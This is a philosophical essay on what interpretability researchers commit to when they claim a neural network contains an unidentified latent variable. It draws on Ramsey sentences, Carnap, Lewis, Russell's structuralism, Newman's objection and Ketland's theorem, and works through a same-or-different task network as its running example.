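# Ontological Commitment to Unidentified Latent Variables in Learned Models

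## What is claimed when someone says that a network contains a hidden variable?

A latent variable is a quantity that researchers infer from quantities they can measure, because nobody measures it directly. The usual textbook example is general intelligence, which psychologists infer from test scores. People who study artificial neural networks make the same kind of claim. They say that a language model contains something that tracks whether a statement is true, or something that governs whether the model refuses a request, often before they can tell what that something is or how the rest of the model uses it. Philosophers call the things that must exist for a claim to be true its ontological commitments. These are hard to identify for claims about networks, partly because "latent variable" and "feature", the main terms in these claims, each have several uses.

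### Networks, activations and directions

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, which may stand for words or pixels, and passes it through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the input x as a⁽⁰⁾ and each later list as a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), where f⁽ˡ⁾ is the function that layer l computes. The numbers in these lists are the network's activations, and a neuron is a single position in a list. Activations change with every input, while the weights, which are the constants inside the functions, change only during training.

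A list of n numbers also fixes a point in a space of n dimensions, so researchers can speak of directions in that space. A direction is a set of proportions in which the activations change together. For instance, the third might rise twice as fast as the seventh falls. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, suppose that networks store information in such directions. In their account, each feature i has its own direction Wᵢ, and the activations are the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where xᵢ is the strength with which feature i is present. Until the definitions below, "feature" means only a proposed building block of the information that the activations carry.

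Researchers look for such units with probes and interventions. A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from the activations. In an intervention, the researcher changes the activations partway through a run, lets the remaining layers compute as usual, and compares the output with that of the unchanged run.

### The same-or-different task

The claims are easier to compare using a small task. A network receives two pairs of items and must output True if the items are the same in both pairs or different in both.

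| Items | First pair | Second pair | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | same | same | True |
| A, B, C, D | different | different | True |
| A, B, C, C | different | same | False |
| A, A, B, C | same | different | False |

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a three-layer network trained on this task. In the version in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), each of the four items is a list of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, and two items are equal only if all four numbers match. The input is therefore sixteen numbers long, and the correct answer is ((x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄)).

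Tasks of this kind predate the networks. *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks* (2024) takes its versions from David Premack's 1983 work on reasoning in primates. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020) describes a 1997 experiment in which chimpanzees succeeded at the two-level judgement only if they had first practised on single pairs. The same paper gave networks comparable practice by training them to judge single pairs, then reusing them as components for the full task. The resulting networks performed the full task above chance before any further training.

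*Causal Abstraction* (2023) says the task was chosen partly because an obvious procedure solves it. The procedure checks whether the first pair match, checks whether the second pair match, and then compares the two results. The result of the first step is the hidden variable. It is not given in the input and cannot be inferred from the output alone, because True can be correct whether or not the first pair match. The claim to examine is that something inside a trained network records whether the first pair match.

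That claim could be false of a network that never makes a mistake. If there were only a few items, the network might in effect memorise which combinations of four get True. Or its middle layers might carry only the number of matching pairs, with 0 and 2 leading to True and 1 leading to False. A count of 1 does not specify which pair matched. Earlier layers would still have to supply the information for the count, but that information need not include a separate yes or no about the first pair. By contrast, *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks* holds that a closely related task, finding the pair that shows the same relation as a sample pair, requires, at least in principle, registers that store the relations for a time. This is a natural presumption, but it is inferred from the task, and examining the inside of the network could overturn it.

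### Three things called latent variables

The phrase "the latent variable for the first pair" could refer to a cause of the data. Two lists of four numbers drawn at random almost never match, so whoever prepares the training examples has to decide for each one whether the first pair will match, and pick the items accordingly. That decision is a hidden cause of the sixteen numbers the network receives. Causal representation learning, a branch of machine learning, uses "latent variable" in this sense. Its practitioners assume, as Joshi and colleagues describe it, that true factors c produce the observations x through an unknown function g, and they ask under what conditions one can recover c from x.

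The phrase could also refer to a quantity that the network's activations encode and its later layers use. Or it could refer to part of the researcher's own model of the network. For example, the variable for "first pair equal?" belongs to the step-by-step procedure, whether or not the network works that way. Similarly, the units of a sparse autoencoder belong to a second network, which researchers train to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active units out of a large set.

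The decision behind the data, the encoded quantity and the variable in the procedure all take the same value on every example if the trained network follows the obvious procedure. This makes it easy to establish a claim about one of them and report it as a claim about another.

One such mistake is to infer that the network has learned the first-pair variable because the first-pair decision shaped every example and the network gets every example right. The memorising network is a counterexample. Even methods with a proof of recovery need care. Joshi and colleagues discuss one that recovers whatever varies separately in the data. If every change of sentiment in a set of texts comes with a change of topic, the method returns a quantity that does not separate the two. In *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, Culcu (2025) tried to determine from the literature whether interpretability researchers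 in general take networks to uncover the true factors behind the data. Of the five papers examined, three treated learned structure as a construction and none took the full realist view. With so small a sample, and one person doing all the coding, this is weak evidence about the field.

A claim about the researcher's model can also be mistaken for a claim about the network being studied. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses "feature" in the technical sense of a unit in the sparse autoencoder, and treats the relation between such units and human concepts as undetermined. Someone who reads that a language model "has a coffee feature" will probably conclude that the language model itself contains something that represents coffee. The paper's title warns that the unit may not correspond to coffee. The language model may also lack the feature. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026)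 point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two networks can produce the same outputs by different internal routes, so a stand-in for the original network may contain features that the original lacks.

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, describes a subtler case, in which the pattern is present in the activations. The post distinguishes features of the activations, which help explain the activations' statistics, from features of the model, which the model's own computations use. Suppose that the training examples with a matching first pair happened to contain larger numbers. The activations would probably show a pattern that varies with the size of the numbers, and a method that breaks activations into parts could find it even if no later layer used it.

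It is uncertain how often published claims suggest more than their methods can establish. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with what each method could establish, and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supports. This estimate depends on their assigning a fixed causal strength to verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", and they acknowledge that many authors may use these words out of disciplinary habit.

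### Four levels of knowledge

A speaker who clearly means the encoded quantity may know a lot about it or almost nothing. At minimum, the speaker knows that some state of the network varies with whether the first pair match, and that the later calculation depends on that state. An existence claim can consist of only this. It has the form "there is something that does such and such", which philosophers of science write as a Ramsey sentence, and it is true or false even if nobody ever finds that state.

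Locating a hidden variable means identifying a layer and a direction, or a set of neurons, that encodes it, but the network may encode it elsewhere too. For example, researchers have found a direction in the activations of language models that steers them towards or away from refusing a request. Barez and colleagues caution that this direction may capture only part of a complex representation of refusal across many layers and components. The experiment supports the claim that the network encodes refusal in this place, but not the stronger claim that it does so only there.

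Knowing the content means knowing what the internal state represents. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, borrow a distinction from the philosophy of mind between the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal state, and its content, which is the outside condition the state stands for. In the same-or-different network, one might find a direction along which activations are high when the first pair match and low otherwise. This direction might represent whether the two items are equal, as it appears to, but it could as well represent whether they are very close together or whether their first numbers agree. The training examples would rarely distinguish these contents, because randomly drawn items that differ at all nearly always differ in the first number too. One could distinguish them with a pair chosen to agree in the first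 number and differ in the other three.

The last kind of knowledge is about how the variable interacts with the rest of the network, that is, what sets its value and whether the later layers compare it with a similar record for the second pair or add the two into a count. This knowledge is the most open to revision. Barez and colleagues describe three studies of networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic, all small enough to take apart in detail. One team explained the learned procedure in 2023, a second argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and offered another, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete.

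The levels do not have to come in this order. A researcher may know a variable's location but not its content, as is usual with a neuron that responds to several unrelated things. Williams and colleagues describe introspection experiments in which researchers altered a language model's internal state and examined what the model then reported about itself. According to the philosophers Lederman and Mahowald, the results show that the model could detect some interference, but not that it had access to the content of the inserted state. *Causal Abstraction*, by contrast, includes a network whose weights were set by hand so that it carries out the obvious procedure. Unlike with a trained network, the researchers knew everything about this one from the start.

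### What counts as a feature

Interpretability researchers mostly say "feature" where a statistician might say "latent variable", but have not agreed on a definition. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, calls the notion "central yet elusive". The definition used determines what must exist for the claim that there is a first-pair feature to be true.

Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature. The loosest is any function of the input. The first-pair match is a function of the input, so under this definition it is a feature whatever the network does with it, even if nobody has trained the network. Their own objection was that the definition admits cat, car and the sum of cat and car equally, although the first two seem to be features and the sum seems to be a mixture. They also considered restricting features to properties that humans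 understand, but a network such as AlphaFold, which predicts the folding of proteins, might depend on a chemical structure that nobody understands yet. The definition they mostly had in mind was a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, which they admit is slightly circular. Under this definition, one would establish that the first-pair match is a feature by training larger networks on the task, and could do so without examining the small one.

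Other papers define a feature as something inside the network being studied. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) defines it as a human-interpretable property of the input that the activations encode. For example, the word "dog" might lead a model to encode "animal" and "pet". *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* defines features as fundamental units that cannot be separated into simpler factors. By that definition, the first-pair variable might not qualify even in a network that clearly relies on it, because two items match only when four numbers match, and the network may well represent four partial matches separately before combining them.

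Joshi and colleagues require much less. They count any subspace of the representation space as a feature, the simplest case being a single direction. Features in this sense always exist, and further evidence is needed to show that a particular one means anything. They also note that others use "feature" for single neurons, directions, units of a sparse autoencoder, and nodes in a circuit, which is a set of connected components that together produce some behaviour.

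Barez and colleagues define a feature more strictly, as a geometric structure whose activation predicts the presence of a concept and is causally relevant to it. A successful probe would therefore not be enough to show that the first-pair feature exists. The survey is less clear about which concepts qualify, because it allows for concepts that have no natural human description but then introduces features as representations of human-interpretable concepts.

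Fixing one definition still leaves open how much of the network it covers. The Alignment Forum essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* separates a weak from a strong version of the hypothesis that networks represent features as directions. Roughly, the weak version holds that many features have such directions, and the strong version that directions with specific functions account for everything the network represents. The essay finds considerable evidence for the weak version and regards the strong one as much more speculative. A first-pair direction in the same-or-different network would be one more example supporting the weak version. It would be very little evidence for the strong version, which also implies that the whole route from sixteen numbers to True or False breaks up usefully into such directions. A commenter on the essay credits the strong version with being open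 to counterevidence, but complains that its supporters often left "feature" too vague for anyone to disprove their claims.

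## How can a theory commit us to something it does not identify?

A researcher may claim that some state of the same-or-different network records whether the first pair match, even if they do not yet know which state does. Philosophers have a standard test for what such a claim requires and a standard way to write it.

### Quine's criterion

W. V. Quine gave the test for a theory's ontological commitments in his 1948 essay "On What There Is". It applies to theories written in predicate logic, where "∃x" means "there is something, call it x, such that" and makes x a bound variable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Commitment* quotes him as saying that a theory is committed to just those entities "to which the bound variables of the theory must be capable of referring" if the theory is to be true. A theory that contains ∃x Electron(x) can be true only if x ranges over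 some electrons, so it is committed to electrons. The entry concedes that "commitment" suits people better than theories, and people take on the commitments of the theories they accept.

The entry's elephant example is closer to the present case. The sentence ∃x Elephant(x) is committed to elephants but not to any particular elephant, because no particular one has to be the value of x. Likewise, "there is a state of this network that records whether the first pair match" is true only if such a state exists, but the state need not be any particular neuron or direction.

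The criterion does not settle whether a claim is true, so someone who attributes a first-pair record to a network that merely memorised its answers is still committed to the record. It is hard to state the criterion so that it handles false claims. On one version in the encyclopedia, a theory is committed to centaurs if every collection of things that makes it true contains a centaur. No collection of actual things makes "there are centaurs" true, so that theory trivially meets the condition for centaurs, and equally for unicorns and everything else. Since many existence claims about networks may turn out false, the criterion has to concern what would have to exist if they were true.

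### The Ramsey sentence

Most theories name the things they posit instead of starting with "there is something". In 1929, Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, described how to turn a theory that uses names into one that starts with "there is something". Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, illustrates the method with a detective who tells a company in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, and so on. The listeners have never heard these names before and know about X, Y and Z only from the story. The detective could instead have begun with "There exist X, Y and Z such that" and continued in the same words. This second version is the Ramsey sentence of the first, and it would explain the evidence equally well.

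For the network, one can start from a small theory with two new names, P and Q:

1. The network goes into state P when the first two items are equal, and only then.
2. The network goes into state Q when the last two items are equal, and only then.
3. Being in both states or in neither causes the network to output True, and being in just one causes it to output False.

P and Q are the theoretical terms, t. The other terms, o, are those that people understood before the theory, such as "equal", "causes" and "output", and the whole theory is T(t, o). Ramsey had observational terms in mind for o, but Lewis allows any older term, including mathematical ones and words such as "because". Replacing each theoretical term with a variable wherever it occurs gives T(x, o), where x stands for a pair of unnamed states. T(x, o) is a description that a given pair of states may or may not fit, so it is not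 yet true or false. Putting "there exist" in front produces the Ramsey sentence, ∃x T(x, o). In words, there are two states such that the network goes into one exactly when the first two items are equal and into the other exactly when the last two are, and its being in both, neither or just one of them causes the output in the way described.

The three conditions make up the role, and any pair of states that meets them is a realiser. The realiser might be two neurons, two directions in the second layer, or a neuron and some pattern spread over many others. The Ramsey sentence would be true in each case, so a person who accepts it is committed to there being a realiser without taking a view on which one it is.

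Ramsey saw that the change of form preserves all testable content. Cei and French (2006) give the short proof in *Looking for structure in all the wrong places*. Suppose T(t, o) implies some sentence S that contains no theoretical term, for instance that the input A, B, C, C produces False. Since S contains neither P nor Q, the derivation cannot depend on what those names stand for. S therefore follows from T(x, o) whatever x is, so it also follows from the claim that something fits the description.

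The Ramsey sentence is less convenient, though, because any later claim about P has to go inside the same "there exist". Ramsey compared such additions to sentences in a story that begins "Once upon a time", which are not complete statements apart from the story. This matters for interpretability because its results are published in separate papers. One experiment may show that something in a network records whether the first pair match, and another that something in the second layer drives the output. These results don't establish that one thing does both, because each has its own "there is". Combining them requires evidence that they are about the same state.

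### The Carnap sentence

Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical empiricist, used Ramsey's device to divide a theory in two. The Ramsey sentence is one part. The other is a conditional that philosophers now call the Carnap sentence:

∃x T(x, o) → T(t, o)

For the network, the Carnap sentence means that if any two states fill the two roles, then P and Q do. As Lewis (1970) explains in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, the Ramsey and Carnap sentences are together equivalent to the original theory, but the Carnap sentence alone implies nothing in the old vocabulary except truths of logic. It is automatically true if no states fill the roles, and if some do, we can make it true by letting P and Q name them, so no discovery about the network could count against it. Carnap therefore took the Ramsey sentence to contain all the theory's factual content, and treated the Carnap sentence as a stipulation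 of what the new words mean.

The division helps identify what a disagreement is about. Suppose two researchers agree that a state occurs when the first two items are equal and that it affects the output, but only one of them will call it an equality feature. They disagree about a word, and further experiments of the same kind will not resolve that. If one of them instead denies that any single state both occurs under that condition and affects the output, they disagree about the Ramsey sentence, and an experiment might settle it.

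Zahar (2004), in *Ramseyfication and structural realism*, doubts that the conditional is true by meaning alone. "All birds are animals" is true by meaning if "bird" abbreviates a list of properties that includes those of animals. Carnap wanted the sentence to have the same status when "bird" is an undefined basic word, but Zahar replies that it is then an ordinary factual judgement. This objection seems weak for a name like P, which someone coined for one theory and may define at will. It has more force for "truth" or "deception", which had meanings long before anyone looked for their counterparts in a network. A researcher who declares that whatever fills a certain role is the model's deception feature is therefore doing more than stipulating what a word means.

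### What the new terms name

Carnap's conditional leaves open which realiser the terms name if there are several. He defined theoretical terms with an operator, borrowed from the mathematician David Hilbert, that selects some member of a class without specifying which. He valued this looseness because it left physicists free to add postulates later.

Lewis thought this conceded too much to people who regard theories as mere calculating devices. He proposed that the terms name the only realiser, so that P is the first member of the only pair of states that fits the description. A theory then implies slightly more than its Ramsey sentence, because it also implies that nothing else fits.

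One of Lewis's examples in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* is close to a neural network. People know a machine only by rules of the form "in state 1, this input puts it into state 2 and produces that output". Later they learn how the machine works and find that only certain physical states fit the rules. They can then deduce which physical state is state 1. Philosophers had usually treated such an identification as an extra assumption that scientists adopt for simplicity. Lewis treated it as a deduction: P is whatever fills the role, this direction fills the role, so P is this direction.

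Researchers with access to a network can read every weight and activation from the start, but the deduction also requires ruling out the other candidates. Lewis expected that to be possible for ordinary electromechanical machines, where only states such as currents, voltages and the positions of moving parts seem to cause the outputs. Researchers have no similarly agreed list for networks, where the candidates include neurons, directions and regions of activation space. If one direction fits P's role, a slightly tilted one may fit almost as well, and an earlier layer may carry a copy of the same information, so having several realisers could be normal.

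In 1970 Lewis held that if a theory has no realiser, its terms name nothing, as people now say of "phlogiston", the substance once supposed to be given off in burning. If a theory has several realisers, he held, its terms also name nothing and the theory is false. He saw no reason why scientists should not hope to avoid having several realisers. He mostly set aside near-realisers, which fit only a slightly weakened or corrected version of the theory, though he suggested we might treat the weakened version as the theory that really introduced the terms.

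Lewis later made more allowance for near-realisers. In the 1972 paper, the detective says that Y went to the attic at 11:17 when the right time was 11:37. The story as told fits nobody, but it would be perverse to conclude that there is no Y. Lewis therefore let the terms name the nearest realiser, provided that it is near enough and no other is equally near. In *Naming the Colours* (1997), he put the words "or near enough" into the Ramsey sentence. By then he had also changed his mind about theories with several realisers. Katherine Bedard had proposed in 1993 that in such cases there is no fact about which realiser the terms name, but that whatever holds on every choice of realiser is true. Lewis accepted this for realisers that are sufficiently alike. He still held that the terms name nothing if the realisers are sufficiently different, and that in between it is indeterminate which verdict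 applies.

The later view suits networks better. Suppose a direction correctly marks a matching first pair on 98 inputs out of 100. P does not exist under the strict rule but may well exist under the later view, where slightly tilted alternatives matter about as little as the lack of a sharp boundary to red. However, the later view provides no measure of "near enough". Lewis remarked in 1972 that near-realisation is hard to analyse but easy to understand. That is fair for a mistake about the time, but less so for a direction that gets 80 inputs out of 100 right, where two people with identical measurements could reasonably disagree about whether P exists.

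### The gene before its chemistry

Lewis's biological example is a theory that posits hormones as substances of unspecified composition that certain cells secrete and that regulate certain reactions. The gene is another example, though a longer and messier one.

Gregor Mendel's work on peas, published in 1866, led him to posit factors that plants inherit from both parents, that separate when the plant forms reproductive cells, and that determine traits such as seed shape. When Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "gene" in 1909, he deliberately attached no hypothesis about what genes were. In 1913 Alfred Sturtevant worked out the order of six genes on a fruit-fly chromosome from how often flies inherited them together, so geneticists could say roughly where a gene was long before they could say what it was made of. Thomas Hunt Morgan still held in his 1934 Nobel lecture that it made no difference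 to the breeding experiments whether a gene was a material particle or a hypothetical unit. Many biologists expected genes to be protein, but in 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty published strong evidence that they were DNA.

For several decades, geneticists had good grounds for something like a Ramsey sentence: there are things that pass from parents to offspring in these proportions, lie in this order and affect these traits. The claim was specific even though they did not know the chemistry. It described the role in terms they already understood, such as parents, offspring, traits and ratios, and most conceivable results of a breeding experiment would have counted against it.

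The realiser that biologists found did not fit the role of the gene exactly. Classical geneticists had taken the gene to be the unit of function, the unit of mutation, and the smallest unit that chromosomes exchange when they recombine. In the 1950s Seymour Benzer, working with a virus that infects bacteria, showed that mutation and recombination can affect pieces much smaller than a whole functional gene, so no single unit was all three. Under Lewis's strict rule of 1970, there would be no genes if the role included all three. Biologists kept the word, mainly for the functional unit, which roughly fits Lewis's later view.

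### Ramseyan humility

In "Ramseyan Humility", Lewis argued that nobody will ever identify the fundamental properties that occupy the roles in physics.

The argument, as Cei and French reconstruct it, starts from a complete and true physics that has a term for each fundamental property. The theory's Ramsey sentence has the same empirical success as the theory itself, so all possible evidence supports only the claim that something fills each role. Suppose that two fundamental properties of the same category, A and B, fill two of the roles. Lewis held that no distinct things are necessarily connected and that the laws of nature could have been otherwise, so rearranging the elements of one possible world yields another. A and B have therefore exchanged roles in some possible world. That world differs from ours only if a property can stay the same property while behaving differently, a view called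 quidditism. People there would observe just what we observe, so we can know that something fills each role but not whether it is A or B.

Cei and French present this as a return to the multiple realisation that Lewis had tried to exclude in 1970, but the two papers are easier to reconcile than that suggests. In 1970 Lewis claimed only that we can expect a good theory to have just one actual realiser, and he denied claiming that it could have only one. If there is one actual realiser, the theoretical terms name it. The later argument adds that we can name a property without knowing which property it is.

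One can resist the argument by rejecting quidditism. If a property's identity consists in its role in the laws, the supposed second world is our own, described differently. Cei and French note that the argument also requires giving up the idea that laws hold by natural necessity, which some philosophers will refuse to do.

Other critics accept quidditism but deny that we are ignorant. *A partial defense of Ramseyan humility* says that Ann Whittle appealed to a more lenient account of identification, on which, presumably, knowing enough about what a property does can amount to knowing which property it is. The paper replies that Lewis's demanding account captures at least one legitimate sense of "identify". This is a modest reply, since it allows that we may know what mass is in another sense.

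It is also unclear what kind of argument Lewis was giving. Schwarz, in *Lewis's argument for Humility*, calls it perhaps the most puzzling one he ever gave. According to *Three Arguments For Humility*, it looks like scepticism based on a lack of evidence, but Lewis also relied on principles about meaning. Someone who thinks we can know that we are not dreaming, even though a dream could supply the same evidence, might say we can likewise know that A fills the role and B does not. That reply would not help if our words reach a property only through its role, because we might then be unable even to frame that thought. Leuenberger, in *Humility and constraints on O-language*, considers the argument unconvincing however the debates about knowledge and properties turn out. In Lewis's set-up, the O-language is everything in our language apart from the terms of the final theory. This matters because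 a word in the O-language that already named A directly would let us state which role A fills.

Lewis allowed a possible exception, which Majeed (2016) examines. We could identify the fundamental properties if they are all felt qualities of experience and if having an experience is enough to know which quality we are feeling.

None of this is a reason for humility about networks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Humility Regarding Intrinsic Properties* stresses that such arguments concern only a particular class of properties. Lewis's argument concerns fundamental properties, which he took to be intrinsic and not structural. A state that records whether the first pair match is instead a pattern among numbers, and a researcher can specify it by layer and coordinates without mentioning its role. Not knowing which state it is resembles not knowing the chemistry of the gene in 1920.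 If the state stays unidentified, it will be because nobody has done the right experiments or several states fit the role.

### Does the Ramsey sentence reduce commitment?

Replacing words such as "electron" with variables in a Ramsey sentence may not let an empiricist use the theory without believing in anything unobservable. By Quine's criterion, the replacement may even add commitments. Quine held that "the rose is red" commits us to a rose but not to a property of redness. "There is a property that the rose has" also commits us to a property, because it uses a variable that ranges over properties. However, logic with such variables is second-order, and Quine intended his criterion for first-order logic, in which variables range only over individual things.

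Benétreau-Dupin (2011), in *An Empiricist Criterion of Meaning*, acknowledges this difficulty and tries to remove it. In his view, a theoretical term has empirical meaning if it restricts what can be observed, even if the restriction differs between settings. For instance, the value of a mass restricts the path of an electron in a field by one formula and the orbit of a satellite by another. He then uses a logic developed by Jaakko Hintikka to rewrite Ramsey sentences so that they express dependences between observable quantities without quantifying over properties. An empiricist could accept the rewritten sentences and remain agnostic about theoretical entities.

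Whether this succeeds depends on what commitment is. Cei and French point out, in discussing another problem, that Hintikka's version of a Ramsey sentence is equivalent to the original and so is true in exactly the same models. If a commitment is whatever has to exist for a claim to be true, new notation cannot remove it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine sometimes used a looser test, by which a theory escapes a commitment if some acceptable paraphrase in first-order logic lacks it. Hintikka's logic goes beyond what Quine meant by first-order, so the escape is doubtful even by this test. The first definition seems more useful for networks, because we are asking what is inside them, and rewording a claim does not change that.

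Lewis accepted the commitment to properties, states or whatever else a theory required. He turned predicates into names, so that "is F" became "has F-hood", and quantified over the things named. Zahar shows that classes can also be used in place of properties, which makes the Ramsey sentence first-order if the notion of a class counts as part of logic. The commitment is then to classes. For a network this commitment is very weak, because the class of all activation patterns that follow a matching first pair exists whether or not the network uses it.

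An example of Zahar's shows how weak a Ramsey sentence can be. Suppose a theory consists of "every F is T" and "every T is K", where only T is theoretical. Its Ramsey sentence is "there is some property that every F has and only Ks have". This is equivalent to "every F is K". If there is such a property, every F must be K, and if every F is K, being F is itself such a property. The quantifier requires a property to exist, but being F already meets that requirement.

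The same can happen with a claim about a network, such as "there is a property that the network has whenever the first pair match, and whenever it has that property and the last pair match, it outputs True". This is true of every network that answers correctly, including one that memorised the answers, because having just received a matching first pair is such a property. The theory of P and Q was meant to exclude such cases by requiring internal states that cause the output, so it depends heavily on how one understands "state" and "causes". Replacing these words with variables as well would leave little except a claim about how many things there are, which is the basis of Newman's objection.

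## When is such a claim almost empty?

If variables replace all the descriptive words in a claim, the claim describes only structure. In the 1920s Bertrand Russell held that we know only the structure of the unobserved world, and the case against this view also threatens Ramsey sentences that keep some of their descriptive words.

### Russell's structuralism

In logic, a structure is a set of objects and some relations among them. Frigg and Votsis (2011), in *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism but were afraid to ask*, compare three people of different heights with three books of different prices. "Taller than" orders the people just as "more expensive than" orders the books, so the two trios have the same structure, although height has nothing to do with price. Two structures are the same in this sense, or isomorphic, if their objects can be paired one-to-one so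 that each relation in one structure holds exactly where its counterpart in the other does.

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell argued that we can infer only the structure of the physical events that cause our perceptions. As Demopoulos and Friedman describe his view in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, we know both the quality and the structure of what we perceive, but only the structure of what lies beyond it. Ketland illustrates this with a musical scale in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification, II*. A listener knows how the notes sound and that each is higher than the one before, but can infer only that some relation puts the physical events that cause the notes in the same order.

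Knowledge of the unobserved world would then always have the form "there is a relation R such that, with respect to R, the world has structure W".

### Newman's reply

Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that a statement of this form is true of any collection with enough members. For example, "there is a relation that forms a three-step cycle" is true of any three objects a, b and c. Mathematicians treat a relation as the set of ordered pairs for which it holds, and the set {(a,b), (b,c), (c,a)}, which forms a three-step cycle, exists if a, b and c do. Three objects are also necessary, because the cycle passes through three different objects. The statement therefore means only that there are at least three things.

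The same method works for any structure M and any collection X with at least as many members. We assign each object d in M its own member φ(d) of X. For each relation in M, we form the set of all (φ(d₁), …, φ(dₙ)) for which the relation holds of d₁, …, dₙ. These sets are relations on X, and together they copy M exactly. A smaller collection has too few members for a copy, so "X contains the structure M" is equivalent to |M| ≤ |X|, where the bars denote the number of objects.

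Newman objected that physics is not like this. Whether matter consists of atoms is a question about structure, and physicists needed evidence to answer it. On Russell's view, they could have discovered nothing about the unobserved world except how many things it contains.

The claim remains almost empty even when we specify which objects it concerns. Russell knew that a mathematical theory can have unintended interpretations. Geometry, for instance, is true of triples of numbers as well as of points in space. He could exclude the numbers because only physical points are connected to observation. Demopoulos and Friedman stress that Newman's problem arises after this choice, because the intended objects still stand in countless relations to one another. Similarly, a researcher who points to the second layer of a particular network has specified the objects but not how they must be related.

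Newman showed that excluding relations that are just lists of pairs, such as {(a,b), (b,c), (c,a)}, changes nothing. He called such relations fictitious, meaning that their only property is that they hold between the objects they hold between. Suppose we label a "rock", b "scissors" and c "paper", and say that x is related to y if x's label beats y's in the children's game. This relation holds for the same three pairs, but it follows a rule. (Newman's own example used letters from different alphabets.) The relation is obviously of no importance to physics, but if we know only which things unobserved relations connect, we have no basis for calling one important and another not.

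Russell wrote to Newman in April 1928 that his statements had been "either false or trivial". He explained that he had always assumed more than structure. He had also assumed that a perceived event and an unperceived one can overlap in space and time, and that we can perceive this kind of overlap. The printed letter should be read with some caution because Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that it is missing a crucial "not". Demopoulos and Friedman add that Russell never explained how, under his theory of knowledge, we could know of such a relation beyond our perceptions.

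### The revival of the objection

Demopoulos and Friedman argued in 1985 that Ramsey sentences are little safer than Russell's claims, despite replacing only the theoretical terms and keeping the observational ones. They claimed that set theory alone guarantees the truth of a theory's Ramsey sentence if the theory is consistent, all its observational consequences are true, and the right number of objects exist.

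Suppose that three lamps flash in rotation. One theory is that each lamp has its own hidden trigger and that each trigger sets off the next. If "trigger of" and "sets off" are the theoretical terms, the Ramsey sentence is roughly "There is a relation that pairs each lamp with a different unobserved object, and another relation that connects those objects in the order of the flashes." Three electrons in distant galaxies satisfy this sentence, because one set of pairs assigns an electron to each lamp and another links the electrons in a cycle. The Ramsey sentence is therefore true even if a single timer runs all three lamps.

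This also means rival explanations stop conflicting. As Ketland (2004) notes in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification*, Jane English showed in 1973 that the Ramsey sentences of empirically adequate theories cannot contradict one another. Suppose one researcher thinks a network records separately whether each pair matches, and another thinks it keeps only a count. If they describe the inputs and outputs in ordinary words and replace everything else with variables, both Ramsey sentences can be true of the same network, so the disagreement disappears without anyone learning anything about the network.

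### True consequences and a false Ramsey sentence

The 1985 claim is not quite correct, because a theory's observational consequences can all be true while its Ramsey sentence is false. Ketland's original example used a formal theory of truth. *Does the Truth of a Ramsey Sentence Reduce to its Observational Consequences?* gives a simpler one from a 1978 paper by Johan van Benthem.

The example treats the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, … as the observed objects. The theory includes every truth about them that one can state in first-order logic using 0 and "the next number". It then adds a theoretical term F and three axioms:

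1. 0 is F.
2. If a number is F, so is the next number.
3. Something is not F.

The theory is consistent. There are non-standard models in which all the same first-order truths hold but which contain extra elements that can't be reached by counting up from 0. The axioms hold in such a model if F applies to the ordinary numbers and not to the extra elements. The theory also has no false observational consequence, because it already contains every observational truth and would contradict itself if it implied an observational falsehood.

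The Ramsey sentence, however, requires a set of actual numbers that contains 0, contains the next number after each of its members, and leaves some number out. No such set exists, because any set that meets the first two conditions contains every number, so the Ramsey sentence is false.

The theory has models, but the observed objects don't match the actual numbers in any of them. This can happen only with infinitely many objects. Ketland later showed that on a finite domain it is enough for all observational consequences to be true, at least for theories that use one kind of variable for both observed and unobserved objects. A network on a real computer has finitely many possible states, so this exception probably does little to protect claims about networks.

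### Ketland's theorem

Ketland's 2004 theorem corrects the claim by requiring a matching model. It assumes that the theory distinguishes observed from unobserved objects, and that its Ramsey sentence replaces the terms for relations among unobserved objects and the terms for mixed relations, which connect observed objects to unobserved ones. The theorem is:

A Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has a full model that is empirically correct and has the right number of unobserved objects.

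A model of a theory is any collection of objects and relations in which the theory holds. It is full if "there is a relation" ranges over every set of pairs, triples and so on of its objects, however arbitrary. It is empirically correct if its observed part is isomorphic to the observed part of the actual world. It has the right number of unobserved objects if they can be paired one-to-one with the actual unobserved objects, with none left over on either side.

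The proof uses Newman's method of copying. If the Ramsey sentence is true, the actual objects, with the relations that make it true, form a model of the required kind. Conversely, suppose there is such a model. We can pair its observed objects with the actual observed objects so that their relations match, and pair its unobserved objects with the actual unobserved objects in any way. We then copy the model's remaining relations onto the actual objects, as with the cycle on a, b and c. The theory holds of the actual objects under these copied relations, so its Ramsey sentence is true.

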